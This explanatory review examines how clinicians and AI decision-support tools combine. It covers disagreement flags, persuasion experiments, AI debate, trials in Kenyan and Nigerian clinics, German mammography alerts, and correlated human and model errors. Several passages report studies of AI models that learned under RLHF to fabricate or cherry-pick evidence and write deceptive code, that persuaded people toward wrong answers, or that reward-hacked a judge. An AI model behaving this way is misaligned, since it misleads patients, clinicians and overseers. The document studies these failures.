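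Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead people, and say they don't propose it for practical use. They did not test experts or study how people adapt over time. Chan and colleagues cite the result as a reason to question the ethics of deliberately making a model overconfident in high-stakes settings.

### When language models write the arguments

Ardent chooses from five fixed types of explanation, whereas a language model can write any argument. Training such a model to win people's approval gives it an objective similar to Ardent's, but without the safeguard. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve.

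Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions about long texts, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. For computer programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and they tried at least as hard when judging the trained models as when judging the untrained ones. Without being asked to deceive, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

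*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested the political persuasiveness of 19 models on 76,977 people. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

Persuasive skill is useful when the model is right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people paid to persuade others during an online quiz. Claude was more persuasive both when arguing for right answers, which raised the quiz takers' accuracy, and when arguing for wrong ones, which lowered it.

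*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore an adviser that is always wrong. Participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the always-right model more than the always-wrong one (67% compared with 21%). Among participants who didn't get that feedback, the always-wrong model was persuasive 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%.

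These models had instructions to persuade, even with false claims, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would mislead people. It does show that people may be unable to recognise a bad adviser from its arguments alone. Many doctors are in a similar position, because they find out late or never whether advice was right. Clinics could reduce the problem by telling doctors how earlier disagreements turned out.

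### Hearing both sides

Ardent shows explanations only for the system's proposal. In a debate, by contrast, a different AI argues for each answer, and a person or a weaker AI judges which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their judges. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so an opponent would expose misleading arguments that would go unchallenged with a single adviser.

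Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debater and consultant.

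| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, people with sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate did better in every row, although the difference for sceptical judges could be due to chance. The large gain in the last row is less impressive than it looks because those judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps by bad luck, and ended less than eight points above it. Carro and colleagues also assigned their consultant the false answer as often as the true one, which is unfair to one-sided advice from a system that is usually right, like the AI that raised doctors' scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

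Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters if a hospital hopes to save doctors' time by having a second AI judge the arguments.

Debate might also fix the training problem that Wen and colleagues found. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker AI judged whether each answer was right. When the model only had to convince the judge, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy by about two points.

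In early runs, however, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. The team had to penalise critiques that exceeded a word limit, set at 150 or lower, and they acknowledge that this can leave too little room for a good argument.

A clinical version could have one model argue for the system's advice and another for the doctor's plan, in equally short statements. For her patient with the lung clot, Parker would read the best case for blood thinners next to the best case for monitoring. This would first need a trial with doctors, since the judges in both experiments were members of the public recruited online. One side of each debate was also right in those experiments, whereas a doctor and a decision support system can both be wrong.

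## What flags have achieved in clinics and breast screening

Researchers have tested flags with real patients in Kenya, Nigeria and Germany. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, clinicians who saw flags made fewer errors, but their patients did not clearly recover better. In Nigeria, reviewers who read the notes saw an improvement, but physicians who had examined the same patients mostly did not. In German breast screening, radiologists who reconsidered after an alert found 204 cancers.

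### AI Consult: from a button to an automatic check

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but that clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to catch errors, because people don't ask for help with errors they haven't noticed. Njeri thought the four-month-old boy had a cold, so she would have had little reason to click.

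Clinicians also seemed to follow harmful advice more often than beneficial advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had used the button and judged that 115 of the model's responses (7.8%) contained harmful advice. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of those cases (58%), but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

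This probably makes the clinicians look more gullible than they were. When the team rechecked the most serious cases, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically. Penda's staff set its alert thresholds mainly by writing definitions and examples of red, yellow and green into the model's instructions. They made missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician can't choose tests or reach a diagnosis safely without them. They were more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because early versions raised so many red alerts about these that clinicians would have had to write far more detailed notes than they normally do to act on them all.

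Some false alarms came from the timing of the software's checks, not from its thresholds. In testing, acknowledging one red alert made the software check the next part of the record, even if the clinician was still typing it. The half-written notes then set off another red alert, and the cycle repeated. Penda's engineers fixed this before the launch.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. During the first month, the alerts had little effect. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software logged alerts but did not display them.

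One cause was that the software had become slow under heavy use. Another was that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and told each clinician how often she left red alerts unresolved and how she ranked against her colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

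To measure errors, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could be due to chance, but the later ones are unlikely to be. The improvement suggests that much of the benefit depended on how Penda managed the tool, though the software also improved during that month.

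Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts counts every override as a failure. The clinician who prescribed injections for a patient who was vomiting everything would have been ranked lower for a sensible decision.

Clinicians who saw alerts also triggered fewer of them over time. At the start, 45% of their visits had a red alert the first time the software checked some part of the record. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, while the comparison group stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Some may have learned only to write notes that don't trigger alerts, but first-time red alerts about treatment also fell, by 10 to 15 percentage points, which is harder to explain by changes in note-writing.

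Many errors remained. The published reductions imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, compared with about 49% of visits with it. The colour of the last alert was informative but far from reliable:

| Last alert, shown or silent | Diagnosis rated wrong | Treatment rated wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Red | 46% | 68% |

When a clinician saw a green tick next to her treatment plan, there was therefore about a one-in-three chance that a reviewer would find a meaningful error in it. Some of these errors are probably differences of opinion, because when two reviewers rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

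OpenAI, whose model powers AI Consult, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When two of its models rated the notes in place of the physicians, the measured fall in treatment errors was larger, at 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had influenced how clinicians wrote the notes. The physicians' ratings are better evidence because they avoid this problem.

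The gains came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, so an extra three minutes per patient would be a real burden.

The benefit to patients is much less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call. Patients' later behaviour may also be a poor measure of care. Those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted.

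An infant in the AI group died after a visit with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

### The randomised trial, and why its two results disagree

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed.

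Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the comparison group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after the analysis accounted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77).

The likely explanation is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics. The trial randomised clinicians, who saw different numbers of patients at different places. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the comparison group. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, for instance because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison partly measures the clinics instead of the tool. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result:

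| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 of 5,000 (2.1%) | 90 of 5,000 (1.8%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it come from Clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

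The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a small increase. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. In absolute terms, the best guess is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice.

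The trial may also understate the benefit, because clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could learn from each other. Some in the comparison group may have used AI Consult in the weeks before the trial and kept habits they learned from it.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. But the trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, or in how they treated high blood pressure or malnutrition.

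The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts, 918 of which it considered sound, suggests one reason why better notes might not lead to better care. Clinicians rejected 232 of the alerts, followed 573 in part and followed 195 fully, and the panel judged 716 of these responses unjustified. At least 289 of the unjustified responses must have come from clinicians who followed the advice in part, because refusals and full compliance together made up only 427 responses. If these clinicians mostly did the easy part, such as adding a missing detail to the notes, and left the treatment unchanged, the notes would improve more than the patients' health.

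### A second opinion in Nigeria

A reviewer who has only the notes can't know what the clinician failed to ask or write down. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a physician examine every patient again. At two clinics in the city of Kano, 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients. Each health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model, and wrote a second plan. A physician then examined the patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later rated the two plans without being told which was which.

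The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%, and after 95% of visits they said the feedback had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half said when they left the study that it sometimes made errors. They had to write an explanation for each error they reported, which may have discouraged them from reporting errors.

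The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. After revision, the share of plans lacking a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points and the share lacking necessary care instructions fell by 2.2 points, but the number of useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

Three academic physicians also reviewed the records of 59 patients. They saw the physician's notes, the test results and both of the health worker's plans, but did not meet the patients.

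| Same 59 patients | Reviewers of the records | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after AI feedback | −16 points | −4 points |
| Original plans risking short-term harm | 50% | 90% |
| Change after AI feedback | −13 points | −5 points |

Only the reviewers' changes are statistically significant. The examining physicians' starting figures are high partly because the researchers chose many of these patients for having plans that the physicians had rated badly.

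It isn't obvious which group was right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model suggested more treatment. The reviewers had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The examining physicians may have known that the patient had come for something else, or doubted that the patient would keep taking the drugs. The study shows that the choice of judge can determine whether a tool appears to work. That is a reason for caution about the Kenyan results, because those judges also read only notes.

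Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, then looked at how the feedback had changed the health workers' orders.

| Condition | Change in tests ordered | Positive results among those tests | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 31 removed | 1 | 2.6% |
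| Anaemia | 27 added | 1 | 10.9% |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 added | 1 | 4.2% |

Removing the malaria tests was mostly sensible. The one positive test among them was removed because of a misunderstanding, after the model advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before giving treatment. The extra anaemia tests found no more cases than testing patients at random would have (about three), though the numbers are small. The feedback did not significantly change how often patients' planned treatment matched their test results.

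Why did so much advice achieve so little? On average, the model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest did neither. Health workers followed 37% of the helpful changes and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they filtered out hardly any bad advice. (GPT-5 did the sorting, and the physician's plan wasn't always right.)

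Under the earlier flagging rule, people who respond like this benefit only if more than about half of the advice is right, assuming that good changes help as much as bad ones harm. Of the suggestions that clearly pointed one way or the other, 60% pointed towards the physician's plan, so a small gain is about what we should expect.

The health workers' sparse notes were part of the problem. Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the health worker's plan again, this time with the physician's description of the patient. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but its advice on drugs hardly changed. It still suggested more than one change per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's plan.

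### A safety net in German breast screening

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference at the screening site decides whether to recall her for more tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied software that supports these radiologists at 12 sites, in a project called PRAIM. The software labels the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's list. Its "safety net" covers the most suspicious ones. If the radiologist calls one of these normal, the software shows an alert, marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look.

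At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women.

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called them normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

The alert appeared in about one in 117 examinations, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 15% of all women recalled in the study.

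Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly overstated, because the second radiologist might have caught some of them. But 204 cancers is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the study's separate estimate of the software's overall effect, one extra cancer detected per 1,000.

That estimate needed a correction, because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the normal-labelled examinations quickly with the AI software, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because that viewer had better tools for studying suspicious images. The AI group therefore had more easy examinations and fewer cancers to find. Even so, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the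 AI group and 6.0 in the other group.

To correct for this, the researchers gave most weight to examinations that had a fairly even chance of being in either group, given who read them and whether the software had labelled them normal. The adjusted rates were 6.7 per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls did not increase.

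The team had to change its planned analysis after learning how radiologists were using the software, and some of its members worked for Vara, the company that makes the software, so the result calls for some caution. But several other methods gave similar answers, and a test where the software could not have had an effect found almost none. The randomised Swedish MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI. The increase is probably real, although its size is less certain.

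The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected are harder to assess. When a radiologist dismisses an alert and nobody else is suspicious, the woman has no further tests, so nobody learns whether she had cancer. The conference also decided against recalling 536 women whose alerts the radiologist had accepted. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years which women with rejected alerts have since been diagnosed with cancer.

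That will help, but it can't settle every case. A tumour found two years later may not have been visible at the time of the alert, and a slow-growing one may never cause symptoms. For now, the 48% acceptance rate could reflect good judgment, under-reliance or both.

Some of the extra cancers may not have needed to be found. Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive, made up about 0.6 of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. If many of the early growths would have stayed harmless, the software led to some unnecessary treatment.

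The "normal" label carries the opposite risk, as it may encourage radiologists to look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the label, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers in the examinations labelled normal, but that count excludes any that both radiologists missed.

### Why the results differ

| | AI Consult | Nigerian study | PRAIM |
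|---|---|---|---|
| What the software examined | Clinician's notes | Health worker's notes | The images |
| How often it objected | First check red in 35–45% of visits | 3.8 suggested changes per patient | Alert in 0.9% of examinations |
| Main measure | Treatment failure within 14 days | Errors and harm, as rated by the examining physician | Confirmed cancer |

Several of the differences between these projects probably contributed, but nobody has tested which matter most. In breast screening, the radiologist and the software look at the same images, which contain nearly everything either needs. In a clinic, the software has only what the clinician thought to ask and write down. In three of the safety reports that Korom and colleagues examined, AI Consult could not have prevented the error because the necessary detail was never recorded or the patient left early. But the Nigerian experiment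 with the physicians' notes suggests that better records alone would not be enough.

For flags to be useful, people have to make enough mistakes but also have the skill to recognise a good correction. A radiologist can use years of training to judge the marked area. The Nigerian health workers made many mistakes but had little basis for telling good advice from bad. Penda's clinicians were somewhere in between, and the chain's existing audits and regular feedback may have left them less room to improve. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* includes a similar caution that the tool still needs testing in richer countries, where care is already better.

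PRAIM's alerts also came at a convenient moment, when the radiologist had already formed a view, no patient was waiting in the room, and changing the answer took little effort. The alerts were rare enough to review properly, and radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on the examinations that triggered them. Penda's clinicians had to deal with far more objections while treating a patient.

The choice of outcome may explain much of the contrast between Kenya and Germany. Most people who visit a primary care clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large improvement in decisions could have little effect on treatment failure. PRAIM counted cancers found, which is closer to a measure of correct diagnosis than of health, and AI Consult also did well on diagnosis. If PRAIM had counted deaths from breast cancer over the same period, it would probably have found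 no clear difference either, because few women die so soon after screening.

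## The assumption that at least one party is right

A flag can help only if the person or the software is right. In the German screening project, when both radiologists and the software missed a woman's cancer, the software gave no alert and nobody called her back.

Ardent sets aside cases where both parties are wrong. The at-least-one-right assumption is that for every case *x*, the right action is *a*<sub>human</sub>, *a*<sub>support</sub> or both. Nobody would expect this to hold without exception, but it is reasonable in practice if the joint error rate, *J* (the share of cases where both parties are wrong), is close to zero.

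### What a disagreement guarantees

When a radiologist and an AI tool disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. Both can be wrong only when they agree. Ardent acts only on disagreements, so on yes-or-no questions its assumption that at least one party is right holds in every case it handles.

When there are three or more options, a person and a machine can give different answers that are both wrong. The images in Chan and colleagues' test had ten possible labels, so a volunteer could label a frog a cat while the machine labelled it a truck. The volunteer would learn that the machine's label was different, but if its explanation persuaded them, they would only replace one wrong label with another.

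When the person and the system agree, both can be wrong, no matter how many options there are. No flag appears in these cases because there is no disagreement to flag.

### A ceiling on choosing between two answers

A process that only chooses between two answers is wrong whenever both are wrong, so it can't be right more than 1 − *J* of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for any number of AI models and notes that the idea is older than language models. The limit also applies to a vote, a program that picks which model to trust, and a senior doctor who only sides with one party or the other. To reach it, the process would have to settle every disagreement correctly, and the radiologists in the knee study fell far short of that.

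The ceiling also explains the 95% that Ardent reached in its simulation. For the second type of patient, the clinician was wrong 50% of the time and the machine 10%, independently of each other. Both were therefore wrong in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of cases, so the ceiling was 95%.

The test with volunteers is harder to interpret. People alone were wrong 27.5% of the time and the machine 50%, so if their errors were independent, the ceiling would be about 86%. Volunteers using Ardent reached 83.4%, close to that limit. A correlation of 0.2 between the two sets of errors would lower the ceiling to 82%, below the volunteers' actual score. Perhaps people and the machine had trouble with different images, or the group of about 11 volunteers was lucky. Some volunteers may also have looked again and found an answer that neither party had given.

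The loop allows this, since the person's final action can differ from both earlier answers. In one of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel with a real AI tool. They and the tool were both wrong in 1,371 of 10,580 judgments, but the endoscopists' final answer was right in 245 of those (18%). They also changed 173 answers that both they and the tool had got right. The radiologists in the knee study hardly ever corrected a joint error.

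### Why agreement can mislead

Knowing how accurate each party is doesn't tell us how often both are wrong. If one errs 10% of the time and the other 5%, they could both be wrong in anything from 0% to 5% of cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship, which follows from the definition of correlation:

*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

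Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. The first term is the joint error rate if the errors are independent. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The table shows the effect on a yes-or-no question when each party is wrong 10% of the time.

| Correlation | Both wrong | They agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | Person's errors that a disagreement exposes |
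|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 86.5% | 3.8% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

When the two parties' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the parties agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, but an agreed answer is five times as likely to be wrong. A hospital that tracked only the agreement rate might think the arrangement was working better.

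Even independent errors don't satisfy the assumption exactly. For *J* to be zero in this example, the correlation would have to be about −0.11, which means each party would be unusually reliable on the cases the other gets wrong.

People may overlook correlation when they interpret agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when the two overlap, and so counts the shared part twice. At a correlation of 0.5, a doctor who made this mistake would think an agreed diagnosis had a 1.2% chance of being wrong, when the actual chance was 6%.

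Joint errors can also be common without any correlation. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), an AI and a panel of 48 experts judged 89 pitches for management research. The AI was wrong on 37% of the pitches and the panel's majority on 58%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 19 pitches. Both were wrong on 20 (22%), so the overlap was mainly due to how often each was wrong.

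### 454 second breast cancers

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) give unusually clear figures on errors shared by AI and radiologists in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*. They studied 454 women at a hospital in Seoul who had been treated for cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. The team ran commercial AI software on each woman's mammogram and compared the results with the radiologists' original reports. The table gives the number of cancers in each group, with the number expected if the AI's and radiologists' errors were independent in brackets.

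| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 (145) | 66 (126) | 271 |
| AI missed it | 38 (98) | 145 (85) | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

Of 454 cancers, the radiologists missed 211 and the AI missed 183. The AI found 66 that the radiologists missed, which is a good argument for using it. But both missed the same 145, compared with about 85 if their errors had been independent (211 × 183 / 454). The correlation between their errors is about 0.54.

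A referee who settled all 104 disagreements correctly would have found 309 of the cancers, or 68%. No method of settling disagreements could have found the other 145, because both parties missed them. If the two parties' errors had been independent, the same referee would have found about 369, or 81%.

These figures are probably worse than those in ordinary screening, because four-fifths of the women had dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see. Jung and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the AI and radiologists jointly missed 8% and 22% of cancers, compared with 32% here.

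### Why people and software make the same mistakes

The simplest reason for both to be wrong is that they lack the same information. Some of the Korean cancers did not show up on a mammogram, and doctors found them by other means, such as ultrasound or MRI. A related study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, looked at 46 cancers that women developed between screening rounds. The AI had rated 19 of the earlier screening images as low-risk. When radiologists re-examined those 19, knowing that cancer had followed, they still considered 12 true negatives. Even a better radiologist or AI might have found nothing in those 12 images. AI Consult has the same problem when a clinician forgets to ask about a symptom.

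Another cause is training on human judgments. If radiologists tend to label a subtle kind of tumour as normal, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. Biopsy results are better labels because they can show that the radiologist was wrong. But doctors don't usually biopsy tissue that nobody finds suspicious, so cancers that everyone misses may enter the training data as healthy tissue. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) suggests shared training data, similar rules of thumb and shared biases as likely reasons why most combinations of people and AI fail to beat the better of the two.

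Some cases are also harder than others, for both people and software. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and that a doctor and a system each get 55% of the hard ones wrong but only 5% of the rest. Each is wrong 10% of the time overall. Even if neither influences the other and their errors are independent among the hard cases and among the rest, both are wrong in 3.25% of cases, the same rate the table above gives for a correlation of 0.25.

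The cases that are hard for people only partly overlap with those that are hard for software. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 breast cancers on which AI software and human readers had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. When 14 radiologists looked at all 26, they agreed poorly, so these were difficult images. But the difference in size suggests that each side can catch some kinds of cancer that the other tends to miss.

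Finally, people who see the advice first may adopt its errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human answers to 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. (The researchers deliberately chose questions that were hard for both, so these rates are higher than in most work.)

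Other committees saw up to three of Sonnet's candidate answers, in random order, before giving their own. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, they were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the unaided committees. That implies the joint error rate rose from 22% to about 28%. Results were similar with help from Google's Gemini in a different format, although overall accuracy was slightly higher. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the change. If it did, average accuracy is a poor measure of such assistance, because it can stay the same while people become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

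### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Asking the person to answer before seeing the advice removes only the last of these causes. The classic evidence that separate work can still produce shared errors comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and accepting the output that most of them produced. This would greatly improve reliability if the versions failed independently.

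Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers then ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

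Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of the tests eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared errors came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. In the researchers' early analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so one teacher or group of friends is unlikely to have been responsible. The students gave very similar descriptions of which parts of the task they had found most difficult.

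Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence would predict, and that the result might not extend to other programs. They did not claim that multiple versions are useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue more broadly that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

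### Language models that fail together

AI has made code much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again with multiple versions of a program. A hospital might similarly use a second language model to check the first. But language models' errors overlap a great deal. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

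*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the other 40% of these cases, the models disagreed although both were wrong.

A doctor and a decision support system could disagree even when both are wrong. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and their answers differ in 40% of the cases where both are wrong. They would disagree in 11.2% of all cases, and in about one in five of those disagreements, neither would be right. Anyone who settled these disagreements by deciding which of the two was correct would then accept a wrong answer whichever one they chose.

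Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give.

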